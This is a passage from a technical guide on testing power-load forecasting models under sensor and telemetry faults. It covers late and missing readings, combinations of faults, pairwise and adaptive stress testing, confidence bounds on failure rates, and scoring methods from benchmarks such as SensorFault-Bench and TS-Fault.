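| Remedy | Added delay | Error in the total if the ten circuits are still rising | Error if they stopped rising at 15:50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the late readings | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat the last values | none | −1.5 MW | −0.5 MW |
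| Extend the trend to 16:00 | none | 0 | +1.0 MW |

Waiting for late readings keeps the forecast accurate, but it cuts the control room's notice from 60 minutes to 45. It also works poorly with many channels. If each of 40 circuits has a 99 percent chance of delivering its reading within a minute, independently of the others, all 40 readings arrive within that minute only 67 percent of the time. The software therefore needs a limit on how long it waits. It can also issue a forecast immediately and revise it when late readings arrive. The tester should then score both versions and count how often a revision adds or cancels a warning.

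Repeating the last value works better if the model also receives the value's age, since it can then learn that a 15-minute-old reading is less reliable in the afternoon, when values are rising, than at night. Many systems also reject readings older than a set limit, which has to be longer than the shortest possible delay. With a ten-minute limit, every reading from the ten late circuits would be rejected.

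Rajula compared an age limit with waiting, using synthetic events and a fixed decision rule instead of a trained model. Waiting added a delay of up to several seconds, but the error rate never exceeded 2.4 percent. With an age limit, the software did not wait but used the last acceptable value when a feature was too old. Its error rate was 0.4 percent with a reasonable limit, but 92 percent when the limit was too short for any feature to meet. The real pipeline also failed when the limit was below the predicted threshold, with an error rate of 35 percent. The error rates would differ in another system, but a tester can calculate the threshold in advance from the delays alone.

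Predicting the late values is a more elaborate way of extending a trend. In *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability*, De La Varga, Pineda and colleagues (2026) treated the fast sensors on two simulated grids as punctual and the slower meters as late. On a 30-bus grid, a neural network that estimated the grid's state directly from the punctual readings had a typical voltage error of 0.39 percent. Using a network to predict the late readings, then passing them to a conventional estimator, reduced the error to 0.16 percent. Training that network partly on the final estimate's error reduced the voltage error to about 0.13 percent. The direct network also had about twice the error in the power at each bus, and three times the error on a 33-bus grid.

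The researchers drew each set of loads at random around fixed values, so the data had no order in time and no "last value" to repeat. The study therefore cannot show whether prediction is better than using an old reading, which probably depends on how quickly the load changes during the delay.

Predictions are least reliable when there are few similar past cases. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems* (De La Varga, Morales and Pineda, 2025) looked for recent moments when the on-time readings were similar, and used the late readings from those moments as plausible values for those still missing. Allowing for the possibility that these moments were unrepresentative cut the largest errors by up to 9, 11 and 18 percent on three simulated grids.

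Some models accept readings from any channel at any time, so nobody has to align them first. For seismic networks, Thorossian recommends model designs that accept a varying set of stations, with explicit markers for missing data instead of interpolation. A Gaussian process can also use readings at irregular times, because it needs only the covariance between the values at any two times. This method adds no waiting time but can require a lot of computation. On a 1,354-bus grid, Gao and colleagues would have had to invert a matrix with 22,339 rows. Two approximations made the calculation 18 to 400 times faster.

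Any method that uses a reading's age depends on its timestamp being correct. If the ten circuits' readings are current but their timestamps are 15 minutes slow, extending the trend adds 1.5 MW that the total already includes. A true load of 56.0 MW then becomes 57.5 MW, and the control room gets a false warning. The tester should run the example twice, once with late readings and correct timestamps and once with current readings and slow timestamps.

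## Choosing combinations of conditions and the number of tests

A storm can stop some of the substation's meters from reporting, delay the readings from others and change the load, all within an hour. Most of the tests described so far apply one fault at a time, and a model can pass all of them but fail when two faults occur together.

Small errors can add up. Suppose the control room gets a warning when the forecast reaches 57 MW, and the forecaster would predict 57.6 MW from clean data. Missing data from two circuits lowers the forecast by 0.4 MW, and late readings lower it by another 0.4 MW. With either fault alone, the forecast is 57.2 MW and the control room still gets the warning, but with both it falls to 56.8 MW and no warning is sent.

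Backups can hide larger failures from tests that introduce only one fault at a time. Suppose the load is 57.5 MW and the software fills in missing circuits by subtracting the other circuits' readings from the transformer meter's total. If four of the 40 circuits stop reporting, the software still recovers the right total. If the transformer meter sticks at 53 MW while all 40 circuits are reporting, the forecaster doesn't use the meter, so the fault has no effect. But if both faults occur, the total becomes 53 MW, which is 4.5 MW too low.

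The order of faults can matter too. Suppose a meter reads 5 MW too high for one minute. If its link fails just after that reading and the software repeats the last value, the error stays at 5 MW for the whole outage. If the false reading comes after the link recovers, it raises the circuit's hourly average by only 0.08 MW. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed failure reports and found that failures involving a sequence of events generally depended on whether one event had happened before another.

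Four events can occur in 24 orders, but two tests, one running the events in a chosen order and one in reverse, put every pair in both orders. The equipment also rules out some orders, since an offset in a voltage transformer, for example, always comes before clipping in the converter that reads it. Without such limits, the number of tests grows quickly. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) counts 216 combinations of three disturbances with six levels each, including "none", or 916 if the order matters.

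### A check for interaction

Arif and colleagues also describe a way to check whether two disturbances make each other worse. If a model is right on 90 percent of inputs with one disturbance and 80 percent with another, and the two act independently, it should be right on 72 percent with both. For a load forecaster, "right" could mean an error below 1 MW. Suppose the forecaster is right in only 60 percent of 400 independent windows with both faults. The test statistic is:

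(0.60 − 0.72)² / (0.72 × 0.28 / 400) = 28.6

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so these two faults almost certainly interact.

Multiplying the scores is misleading if the model is often wrong on clean data. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on clean data and with either fault alone, multiplying gives an expected score of only 81 percent with both faults. Dividing each score by the clean score before multiplying corrects this.

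### Faults that occur together

Whether two faults interact is a separate question from how often they coincide. Suppose storms fill 2 percent of hours, and data loss affects 30 percent of storm hours and 1 percent of other hours. Then:

storm and data loss together = 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6% of hours

all data loss = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.58% of hours

expected overlap if the two were independent = 0.02 × 0.0158 = 0.03% of hours

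The two conditions overlap for about 53 hours a year, but a tester who multiplied their overall rates would expect fewer than three hours and might leave the combination out.

Power line outages depend on one another just as strongly. Zhou, Dobson and Wang studied outages on the 528 lines of the Bonneville Power Administration, a US grid operator, in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (2022). Only 1.5 percent of the possible pairs of lines meet at the same bus, but they accounted for 317 of the 392 recorded double outages, or 81 percent. A pair that met at a bus was about 270 times as likely to fail together as a pair that did not. Groups of three lines in which no two meet make up 96 percent of the possible triples, but accounted for one of the 127 triple outages.

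### Replaying recorded combinations

The most realistic combinations are those in the system's own records. Replaying a whole recorded storm preserves the order of the faults, the dependence between them and the load at the time, and it requires no probability estimates. This is the best way to test whether a model would have worked under conditions its users have already faced.

A few years of records contain few combinations, but the tester can apply the patterns in them to other equipment. If ten circuits on one radio channel once failed together, the tester can silence the circuits on each other channel in turn. Zhou and colleagues do something similar when they draw simulated outages from the common patterns rather than from all possible groups of lines.

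### Covering every pair

A designed set of runs can include combinations that nobody has recorded. All-pairs testing, also called pairwise testing, includes every setting of each factor with every setting of every other factor at least once. Four factors with three levels each have 81 full combinations, but nine runs are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Run | Load in one hour | Circuits missing | Delay of other circuits | Transformer meter |
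| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35 MW | none | none | correct |
| 2 | 35 MW | 2 | 2 minutes | stuck |
| 3 | 35 MW | 10 | 25 minutes | 2% low |
| 4 | 50 MW | none | 2 minutes | 2% low |
| 5 | 50 MW | 2 | 25 minutes | correct |
| 6 | 50 MW | 10 | none | stuck |
| 7 | 58 MW | none | 25 minutes | stuck |
| 8 | 58 MW | 2 | none | 2% low |
| 9 | 58 MW | 10 | 2 minutes | correct |

The saving grows with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three levels each have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 runs can cover all the pairs. Each run should still use many windows, including those where a fault would harm the forecast most.

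The nine runs never combine a 58 MW load, ten missing circuits and a stuck transformer meter. Run 6 might produce a large error, but no warning is due at 50 MW, so a test that counted only missed warnings would not detect the error. The four factors have 108 three-way combinations. The nine runs contain only 36 of them, and covering all 108 takes 27 runs.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, warn that pairwise testing may miss 10 to 40 percent of software bugs, or more. In one NASA application, 67 percent of failures each depended on a single setting. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 93 percent of failures, and testing all triples 98 percent. The share of failures that depend on a single setting varies between programs, and was only about 40 percent for a web server (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and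 Assurance* reports that nearly all the failures studied involved six factors or fewer.

These figures are for ordinary software bugs, while a forecaster's error may grow gradually as faults accumulate. There is some evidence that pairs are informative about learned models too. Arif and colleagues tested five image and language models with up to two disturbances at a time, then trained a second model on the results to predict the scores with three or four. Its average error over large groups of tests was less than 7 percent, but its error reached 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the hardest group, in which all three disturbances were strong. None of the five models used telemetry.

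When a run with several faults fails, the tester should repeat it with one fault removed at a time to find which ones contributed to the failure. A run can also pass only because its errors cancel. For example, if one meter reads 1 MW too high and the database writes a zero for another circuit that carries 1 MW, the total will be correct.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a model to fail, which neither replay nor a nine-run table does. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Researchers at NASA, Stanford and elsewhere introduced the method in 2015, and Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give a full account in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They used it to find likely near-collisions in simulations of a new aircraft collision-avoidance system.

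At each step of a simulation, the search program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. The program also gets a large bonus if the run ends in a failure, or otherwise a penalty equal to the "miss distance", which measures how far the run was from failing. For the substation, a failure could be a missed warning, and the miss distance could be how far the forecast was above 57 MW. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence of disturbances with the highest total reward is the most probable one that causes a failure.

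Suppose the forecaster misses a warning only when ten circuits are silent for 30 minutes. If the circuits share a radio channel with the burst probabilities used earlier, a failure this long has a probability of 0.0026 × 0.95²⁹, or about 0.0006 (natural logarithm −7.4), in any given minute. The probability of ten separate modems failing in the same minute is 0.0026¹⁰ (natural logarithm −59.5), so the search would settle on the radio channel. If the tester's fault model treated all circuits as independent, the search would make the same missed warning look practically impossible.

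Bursts need similar care because Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, given the simulator's current state. That state must therefore include whether a burst is in progress. Otherwise, the search will treat each lost reading in a long gap as a separate unlikely event.

The method can also compare two systems by searching for a likely sequence that makes the new one fail but not the old one. This is useful before replacing a forecaster, because a condition that only the old one handles well may not show up in an average score.

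Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, found more failures, and more likely ones, with this method than with baseline methods. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find failures that no system could have avoided, and often the same types. They found more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. At the substation, the search might keep silencing all 40 circuits, which would reveal little about the forecaster. The tester could exclude that case and search again.

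Most published uses involve aircraft, cars and, more recently, ships. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a search program to steer several ships towards another ship that had a collision-avoidance system. The program had access only to the data that the simulated subsystems exchanged, so the researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations. The trained program still worked after they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version. The same property could help a telemetry team, which has to test every new version of a model.

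Power engineers have searched for likely failures of the grid itself for longer. *Predicting Failures in Power Grids* (Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov, 2010) looked for the most probable load changes that would overload a network, using models of Guam's grid and a standard test grid. When the grid was operating normally, changes at only a few buses caused these failures. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes related methods that find the most likely paths to blackouts and cascading failures. In a test of a grid model, such methods could supply the disturbances to the grid itself, and the tester could add the measurement faults.

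### Rejecting impossible combinations

Mistakes in the simulator can lead a search to return cases that could never happen. The tester has to reject these but keep strange readings that faulty equipment could produce. For example, the circuit readings may disagree with the transformer meter because any meter could be broken, but the true loads must always add up to the true total.

The search should therefore choose causes, such as a failed radio channel or an opened breaker, and let the simulator calculate the readings. The tester can then check each case in three steps:

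1. Check that the true state obeys the physical laws of the system. In a grid, for example, the current flowing into every bus must equal the current flowing out.
2. Check that the events are compatible. A link that is completely down cannot deliver late readings at the same time.
3. Ask operators about any remaining case that looks odd, and record the reason for each rejection.

A purely learned simulator may be unreliable in the first step, because stress tests concentrate on unusual conditions, where it is least accurate. In a test on a 14-bus grid, *A Hybrid Simulation of DNN-based Gray Box Models* (2024) found that such a simulator violated the network's physical constraints more severely as generator output moved away from its normal level. A hybrid that kept the network equations and used learned models only for individual devices always satisfied the rule for currents.

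Plausibility can also be part of the reward. Sitorus and colleagues penalised abrupt changes of course, which real ships rarely make. A penalty like this discourages unlikely behaviour but doesn't prevent it, so physical laws should remain strict limits.

Each of the nine runs in the all-pairs table contains six pairs of conditions that appear in no other run. If one of these pairs is impossible, deleting the run would leave the other five untested, so the tester has to cover them in new runs.

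### How many observations a test contains

Suppose a test report says that a model forecast 10,000 windows during outages, and that all of these windows came from 12 outages. Windows from the same outage share the same missing circuits, weather and load, so their errors are similar. A standard formula gives the number of independent windows that would provide as much information about the average error:

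effective number = windows / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of windows per outage, about 833, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same outage. The 10,000 windows are equivalent to about 13 independent ones if ρ is 0.9, and 24 if ρ is 0.5.

The difference greatly affects the confidence interval for a failure rate. Suppose there are 12 outages of equal length, and the model fails throughout three of them and works correctly in the rest. Treating all the windows as independent gives a failure rate of 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24.2 to 25.8 percent. Counting three failures in 12 outages gives an interval from about 5 to 57 percent.

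To count episodes, the tester needs a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Zhou and colleagues started a new group of line outages after a gap of an hour or more. Under this rule, a storm that knocks out a radio mast in the morning and again in the afternoon would count as two episodes, although the same storm caused both. The tester should choose the rule before seeing the model's results, then check whether requiring a gap of a day instead would change the conclusion.

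Large outage databases can be misleading for the same reason. In *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026) used 525,360 US outage records from 2015 to 2023 and noted that related records may come from the same disturbance. They split the records at random to test a model that predicts severe outages. They acknowledge that this does not show how well the model would do on new disturbances or in later years.

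### When nothing fails

If a model passes n independent episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be well above zero. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which n passes in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − upper bound)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n

| Independent episodes, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | 22% |
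| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to episodes like those in the test. One failure in 30 episodes raises it to about 15 percent, and a test with one failure needs about 473 episodes to bring the bound down to 1 percent.

In two years, the substation had nine episodes with several missing circuits, or 4.5 a year. Collecting 30 would take almost seven years, and collecting 300 would take 67. Twenty similar substations could supply 300 in a little over three years if their episodes were independent, but a regional storm that affects all 20 should count as one episode.

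The bound is easier to interpret when multiplied by the number of episodes per year. At 4.5 episodes a year, a failure rate of 9.5 percent would mean a failure about every two years and four months. The substation's owner can decide whether that is tolerable.

### Resampling whole episodes

The average error also needs an interval, and resampling whole episodes is a simple way to get one. Suppose the forecaster's average errors in 12 outages, in MW, were 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0. The overall average is 1.0 MW, exactly at the limit in the substation's contract. The tester then:

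1. draws 12 outages at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the windows of each one together
2. calculates the average error of that draw
3. repeats this 10,000 times
4. takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

If the outages have equal weight, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 MW, so the tester can't tell whether the model meets the limit. Drawing 10,000 individual windows instead of outages, with a standard deviation of 1 MW, would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.98 to 1.02 MW. To compare two models, the tester should use the same outages for both in each draw and calculate the difference, because some outages are harder for every model.

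Resampling can't produce an outage worse than any in the list, and with only 12 outages the interval is often too narrow. Resampling also doesn't work when there were no failures, because every draw then has a failure rate of zero and both ends of the interval are zero. In that case, the tester should use the bound in the table above.

### What simulated episodes can add

Simulation can easily produce 10,000 outages. If a model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03 percent, but only for outages drawn the way the simulator draws them. The real rate also depends on how often each condition occurs:

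real failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of time in the condition × failure rate in the condition)

Suppose a model fails in 20 percent of the hours when a storm and data loss coincide, and never at other times. With the true overlap of 0.6 percent of all hours, it fails for about 10.5 hours a year. A simulator that treated storms and data loss as independent would estimate about half an hour a year, and simulating more hours would not correct the error.

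The study by Graham and colleagues shows why the severity of a simulated failure may not indicate how often such a failure would really happen. They damaged clusters of power and communication equipment together on a simulated 118-bus grid. They set the size of each cluster by converting the number of customers affected in recorded outages into a share of substations between 15 and 35 percent. They chose this range to avoid trivial damage and near-total failure, and they state that the conversion is not physical. In the worst scenario, the network kept about 60 percent of its ability to operate. This figure is useful for comparing scenarios but does not show how often a real grid would lose that much.

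Failures found by a search are even less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because the search is designed to find them. Importance sampling can correct for this if the search draws cases with known probabilities. If half the simulated hours are storms with data loss, instead of 0.6 percent, each of those hours gets a weight of 0.006/0.5, or 0.012. The estimate still depends on the 0.6 percent figure, which has to come from records.

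### Keeping some combinations unseen

Once engineers have fixed the failures that a test found, passing the same test is weak evidence about other combinations of conditions. Dawson and Fan showed this on a simulated 14-bus grid in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (2023). One program searched for harmful line outages while another adjusted the generators to withstand them. The final settings withstood all ten outage cases that the search had found, but broke voltage or power limits in 17.7 percent of a million random cases.

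They instead drew a varied set of cases, giving more weight to those that were both likely and severe. The resulting settings were more robust but more expensive on average, and no random case was worse than the worst one predicted. The tests covered only small grids.

The tester should set aside some combinations of conditions before development starts, preferably leaving them with someone outside the modelling team. For recorded faults, the tester should set aside whole episodes from the latest period. Zhou and colleagues kept the last five of their 19 years of data for testing. Thorossian recommends also holding out whole stations and regions in seismic monitoring, and a utility with many substations could do the same.

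Some of the combinations should consist of faults that the team has already seen separately, because these test whether the model handles the combination itself. After the nine all-pairs runs, for example, 72 of the 81 combinations remain untested. Suppose the tester picks ten of these at random for the final test. If the model fails in 18 of the 72, the chance that the ten include at least one failure is about 96 percent. If it fails in only seven, the chance is about 67 percent.

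Any use of these combinations during development weakens the final test, even if the model never trains on them. For example, Arif and colleagues used some measured results with three disturbances to choose their prediction model's settings, so their test of those predictions was not completely blind. If engineers change a model because it failed the final test, the next final test needs new combinations.

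When there are few real episodes, holding some out for testing removes a large share of the training data. If the substation's owner reserves three of the nine outages and the model passes all three, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 63 percent. Testing on those three outages could reveal a serious weakness, but passing them would be little evidence that the model is reliable.

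## Scoring models under faults

A full set of tests produces an error for each model under each condition. Different ways of combining those errors can put different models first, so the tester should choose the method before seeing the results.

### Clean error, fault-time error and their ratio

The degradation ratio compares a model's fault-time error with its clean error for one fault at a time. If a test includes several faults, the tester can summarise the fault-time errors in two ways:

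average case = sum over all faults of (share of fault time × fault-time error)

worst case = largest fault-time error

Suppose the substation's forecaster has an error of 0.5 MW when one circuit sends no data and 6 MW when ten send none. If single-circuit faults account for 95 percent of the fault time and ten-circuit faults for the rest, the average error is 0.78 MW and the worst-case error is 6 MW. Calculating the average requires good estimates of how often each fault occurs. The worst case does not, but it depends entirely on one fault, which the tester may have made unrealistically severe.

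The degradation ratio is misleading on its own. A forecaster that always predicts 40 MW makes the same errors with and without faults, so its ratio is a perfect 1.

The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. In a 2026 experiment, Windmann and colleagues used PatchTST, a neural network, to forecast an electrical transformer's oil temperature. When it forecast the next six hours, the most harmful fault raised the mean squared error from 0.018 to 0.112, a ratio of 6.2. When it forecast the next 96 hours, the same fault raised the error from 0.111 to 0.195, a ratio of 1.8. The fault added a similar amount of error in both cases, but the ratio was higher for the six-hour forecast because its error was much lower without the fault.

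### A break-even share of faulty time

| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Model A is more accurate on clean data and model B is more accurate during faults. If faults are present for a share q of the time, then:

average error = (1 − q) × clean error + q × fault-time error

This gives 0.20 + 1.80q for A and 0.30 + 0.15q for B. The two are equal when q is 0.10/1.65, or about 6 percent, so A is better on average only if faults fill less than about 530 hours a year. For any two models like these:

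break-even share = clean advantage / (clean advantage + fault-time disadvantage)

Here, A's clean advantage is 0.10 and its fault-time disadvantage is 1.55.

The tester should calculate q for the hours in which the forecast affects a decision. At the substation, several circuits stop reporting at the same time for about 4.5 hours a year. Over the whole year, that makes q 0.05 percent, which strongly favours A. But about 1.5 of those hours fall within the 50 hours a year when the load exceeds 57 MW and warnings are needed, so q for those 50 hours is 3 percent. Late readings and stuck meters could easily raise it above 6 percent.

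### The cost of missed and false warnings

Average error is still only a substitute for what the control room cares about. An error of 3 MW at a load of 35 MW changes nothing, while an error of 0.5 MW near the warning level can hide an overload. It is therefore better to count wrong warnings and give each kind a cost:

total cost = missed warnings × cost of a miss + false warnings × cost of a false warning

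Suppose two forecasters, C and D, run during the same 200 hours of faults, and the load exceeds 57 MW in 20 of those hours. A missed warning costs $20,000 and a false one $500:

| Forecaster | Missed warnings | False warnings | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 2 | 30 | $55,000 |
| D | 6 | 5 | $122,500 |

C misses four fewer overloads than D but gives 25 more false warnings, so it costs less overall if a missed overload costs more than 6.25 times as much as a false warning. An owner may be sure that it does without knowing exactly what an overload costs. D could still have the lower squared error, for example if C is often wrong at night.

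The costs also determine when to warn. If a correct decision costs nothing, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of an overload exceeds:

cost of a false warning / (cost of a false warning + cost of a miss)

With these costs, that probability is 2.4 percent. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of σ, the control room should warn when the forecast exceeds 57 − 1.97σ. On clean data, σ is 0.4 MW and the warning level is 56.2 MW. If σ rises to 2 MW during a fault, the level should fall to 53.1 MW. Software that detects the fault can make this change, and the test should then score the forecaster and the warning rule together. The formula doesn't correct for bias, so it won't lower the warning level enough if the database has replaced missing loads with zeros.

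Jain writes in *Structured Error Analysis* that in phone networks, a missed fault may cause an outage while a false alarm wastes a site visit, but many training methods treat the two errors as equally bad. A maintenance model can then score well by predicting that a type of equipment that rarely fails will never fail.

### SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, to report clean error, fault-time error and the ratio together. It uses four datasets of hourly readings:

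| Dataset | Input channels | What the model forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality in Beijing | 12 | fine-particle pollution for 6 hours |
| A wind turbine at Penmanshiel | 65 | power output for 6 hours |
| An electricity transformer (ETTh1) | 7 | all 7 channels for 96 hours |
| Traffic on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | all 862 channels for 96 hours |

Each model receives the last 96 hours of readings. The first 60 percent of each record is for training, the next 20 percent for choosing settings and the last 20 percent for testing. The eight faults have these strengths at a severity of 1, where one unit is a channel's standard deviation in the training data:

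| Fault | Strength at severity 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Drift | constant offset of 0.75 units |
| Attenuation | signal shrinks to a quarter of its size |
| Noise | random scatter of 1 unit |
| Spike | one reading 7.5 units too high |
| Time stretch | half the window runs five times too slowly |
| Time compression | half the window runs ten times too fast |
| Stuck sensor | one value repeats for almost the whole window |
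| Missing data | all channels repeat their last value for half the window |

The strength grows in proportion to the severity, s. For every fault except missing data, the number of affected channels also grows in proportion to s, from one to half of the channels that measure continuous quantities. At s = 0.5, for example, the noise fault adds scatter of 0.5 units to two of the transformer's seven channels. Like the group's 2025 benchmark, SensorFault-Bench applies the faults after standardising the data, so attenuation pulls readings towards their average instead of towards zero.

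The researchers drew 10,000 test windows from each dataset and applied each fault to every window at a random severity between 0 and 1. For each model:

ratio for one fault = mean squared error with that fault / clean mean squared error

worst ratio = largest of the eight ratios

worst fault-time error = mean squared error with the fault that gives the worst ratio

The "worst" fault is the type that does the most harm on average across all severities. A severe episode could produce a much larger error than that average.

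### The best models on clean and faulty data

The comparison covered five trained models: DLinear (linear), GRU (a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one reading to the next), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (a network of simple layers) and PatchTST (a transformer that reads the series in patches). It also included Chronos-2, a pretrained model, and a naive rule that repeats the last value or the last day.

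| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest worst ratio | Lowest fault-time error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.15 | GRU, 0.352 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.06 | GRU, 0.368 |
| Transformer | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.06 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.18 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

The most accurate model on clean data was also the most accurate under faults on just one of the four datasets. On the other three, its error under faults was only 3 to 8 percent higher than the best model's. On the traffic data, missing readings were the worst fault for both PatchTST and ModernTCN, so the break-even formula applies directly. PatchTST's error is 0.122 lower than ModernTCN's on clean data and 0.031 higher when readings are missing, so PatchTST is the better choice unless readings are missing more than about 80 percent of the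 time.

A model can have a low ratio and still predict poorly. On the transformer data, GRU had the lowest ratio, but its error on clean data (0.664) was higher than the error from repeating the previous day (0.634). On the traffic data, the naive rule had a lower ratio than PatchTST (1.21 against 1.68) but twice the error under faults.

The results also depend on how common severe faults are. When Windmann and colleagues made mild faults more likely, reducing the average severity from 1/2 to 1/3, the model with the lowest error during faults changed on two of the four datasets. On the traffic data, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN. A utility should set the benchmark's fault severities from its own records before using the benchmark to choose a model.

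The researchers tried up to 40 settings for each type of model and chose among them using only clean data, because operators rarely know in advance which fault will occur. When several settings are almost equally accurate, this method can choose one that handles faults much worse than the others. In one training run on the Beijing data, the chosen version of PatchTST had a worst ratio of 3.46. The runner-up's validation error was only 0.7 percent higher, and its worst ratio was 1.33.

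Fourteen settings came within 3 percent of the best validation error, and four of them combined a large network with a high learning rate. Those four were most sensitive to a single spike, with an average ratio of 2.4, while the other ten were most sensitive to noise and averaged 1.3. Running the fault tests on every nearly tied candidate would have shown this difference with little extra work, as long as the tester used validation data and kept the final test data unseen.

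### Remedies that help in some cases

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven ways of making models more robust, and none worked on every dataset. Adversarial training, which adds small disturbances chosen to increase the model's error, lowered the average worst ratio by 0.14 on the Beijing data and 0.06 on the wind data. It had no effect on the transformer data and raised the ratio by 0.02 on the traffic data.

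Training on artificial faults of types not used in the test lowered the ratio on the traffic data by 0.03 on average. Most of this drop came from PatchTST, and the ratio rose for GRU and TSMixer. On the Beijing and wind data, the average effect changed sign between training runs. Combining several models reduced error most consistently, and in the main run it lowered both clean and fault-time error on all four datasets.

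Instance normalisation had opposite effects on clean error and on the ratio. This method subtracts each channel's average over the current window, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after the forecast:

| Change due to instance normalisation | Transformer | Traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean error | −0.045 | −0.063 |
| Worst ratio | +0.124 | +0.267 |
| Worst fault-time error | +0.010 | +0.071 |

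A likely reason is that a lasting fault changes the average and standard deviation. Suppose a circuit's load averages 1.5 MW over the window but its meter reads 0.3 MW too high. The software subtracts 1.8 MW, so the network receives the same numbers as it would from a correct meter. The software then adds 1.8 MW back, which makes the forecast 0.3 MW too high whatever the network has learned. A stuck meter's readings have a standard deviation near zero, so its forecast will be almost flat. The researchers suggest this mechanism but did not isolate its effect.

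When mild faults were more common, instance normalisation slightly lowered the fault-time error on both datasets, although it still raised the ratio. A utility whose faults are mostly mild could reasonably keep the normalisation.

### The 2025 scoring method

The 2025 benchmark by Windmann and colleagues combined a model's results into a single robustness score. For each fault, they divided the clean error by the error during the fault in each window and averaged the ratios over all windows and severities. They multiplied the scores for the different faults together, so that complete failure under one fault would bring the overall score close to zero.

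Averaging ratios window by window gives great weight to easy windows. Suppose a fault raises the error from 0.01 to 0.10 in one window and from 1.0 to 1.1 in another. Dividing the clean error by the faulted error gives scores of 0.10 and 0.91. Their average is 0.50, which corresponds to a doubling of the error. SensorFault-Bench would report the increase in total error, which is only 19 percent, from 1.01 to 1.20.

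Multiplying the per-fault scores makes the overall score depend on the number of faults. If ten faults had done equal harm, DLinear's score of 0.28 and the LSTM's 0.64 would correspond to about 0.88 and 0.96 per fault, a much smaller gap.

The LSTM's score may also have benefited from its high error on clean data, which rose from 0.26 on the validation data to 0.50 on the later test data. DLinear's rose only from 0.22 to 0.26. Windmann and colleagues suggest instead that recurrent networks such as the LSTM rely mainly on recent readings, which would protect them from faults earlier in the window. That could not explain resistance to an offset that lasts for the whole window.

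### TS-Fault

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models and found that those more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust. The rank correlation between clean-data accuracy and robustness was −0.544, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 0 means no relation. iTransformer ranked third in accuracy on clean data but last in robustness.

The researchers used six datasets on transformers, electricity use and weather. Each model received 336 readings and forecast the next 96. The faults came in four modes, each with five levels of difficulty, and the researchers placed them in the part of the input likely to influence the forecast most. A tenfold failure is a combination of model, dataset, mode and level in which the error is at least ten times the clean error:

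| Mode | What the model receives | Median rise in error | Tenfold failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-warped shock | a brief false event with distorted timing | 3.7% | 0 |
| Dependency fracture | related channels respond to an event with the wrong delay, size or direction | 0.1% | 0 |
| Regime transition | a new trend, level and seasonal pattern, with readings missing around the change | about 18,000% | 537 |
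| Cascading failure | a sensor error that spreads to other channels, which also lose readings | about 1,400% | 347 |

All 884 tenfold failures occurred in two of the four modes. In the other two, the faults barely changed the models' errors, so the ranking of models by error also changed little, with correlations of 0.925 and 0.952 between the clean and faulted rankings.

### Does accuracy really reduce robustness?

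The correlation of −0.544 depends on how Zhao and colleagues ranked the models for robustness, which was by the median percentage rise in error over all test configurations. Half of the configurations used the two nearly harmless modes, so the median lies close to the boundary between harmless and severe faults and reflects little about the severe ones. This probably explains why a network called TCN ranked first in robustness even though its median error rose by 900 percent in the regime-transition mode, compared with only 9 percent for the second-ranked LSTM.

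A percentage rise also has the same weakness as the degradation ratio, because it divides by the clean error, which is smaller for more accurate models. Ranking the models by their published average errors during faults instead gives a correlation with clean error of about +0.05. By that measure, clean accuracy barely predicts which model will be best during faults, but choosing a model by its clean accuracy does not tend to select the worst ones either.

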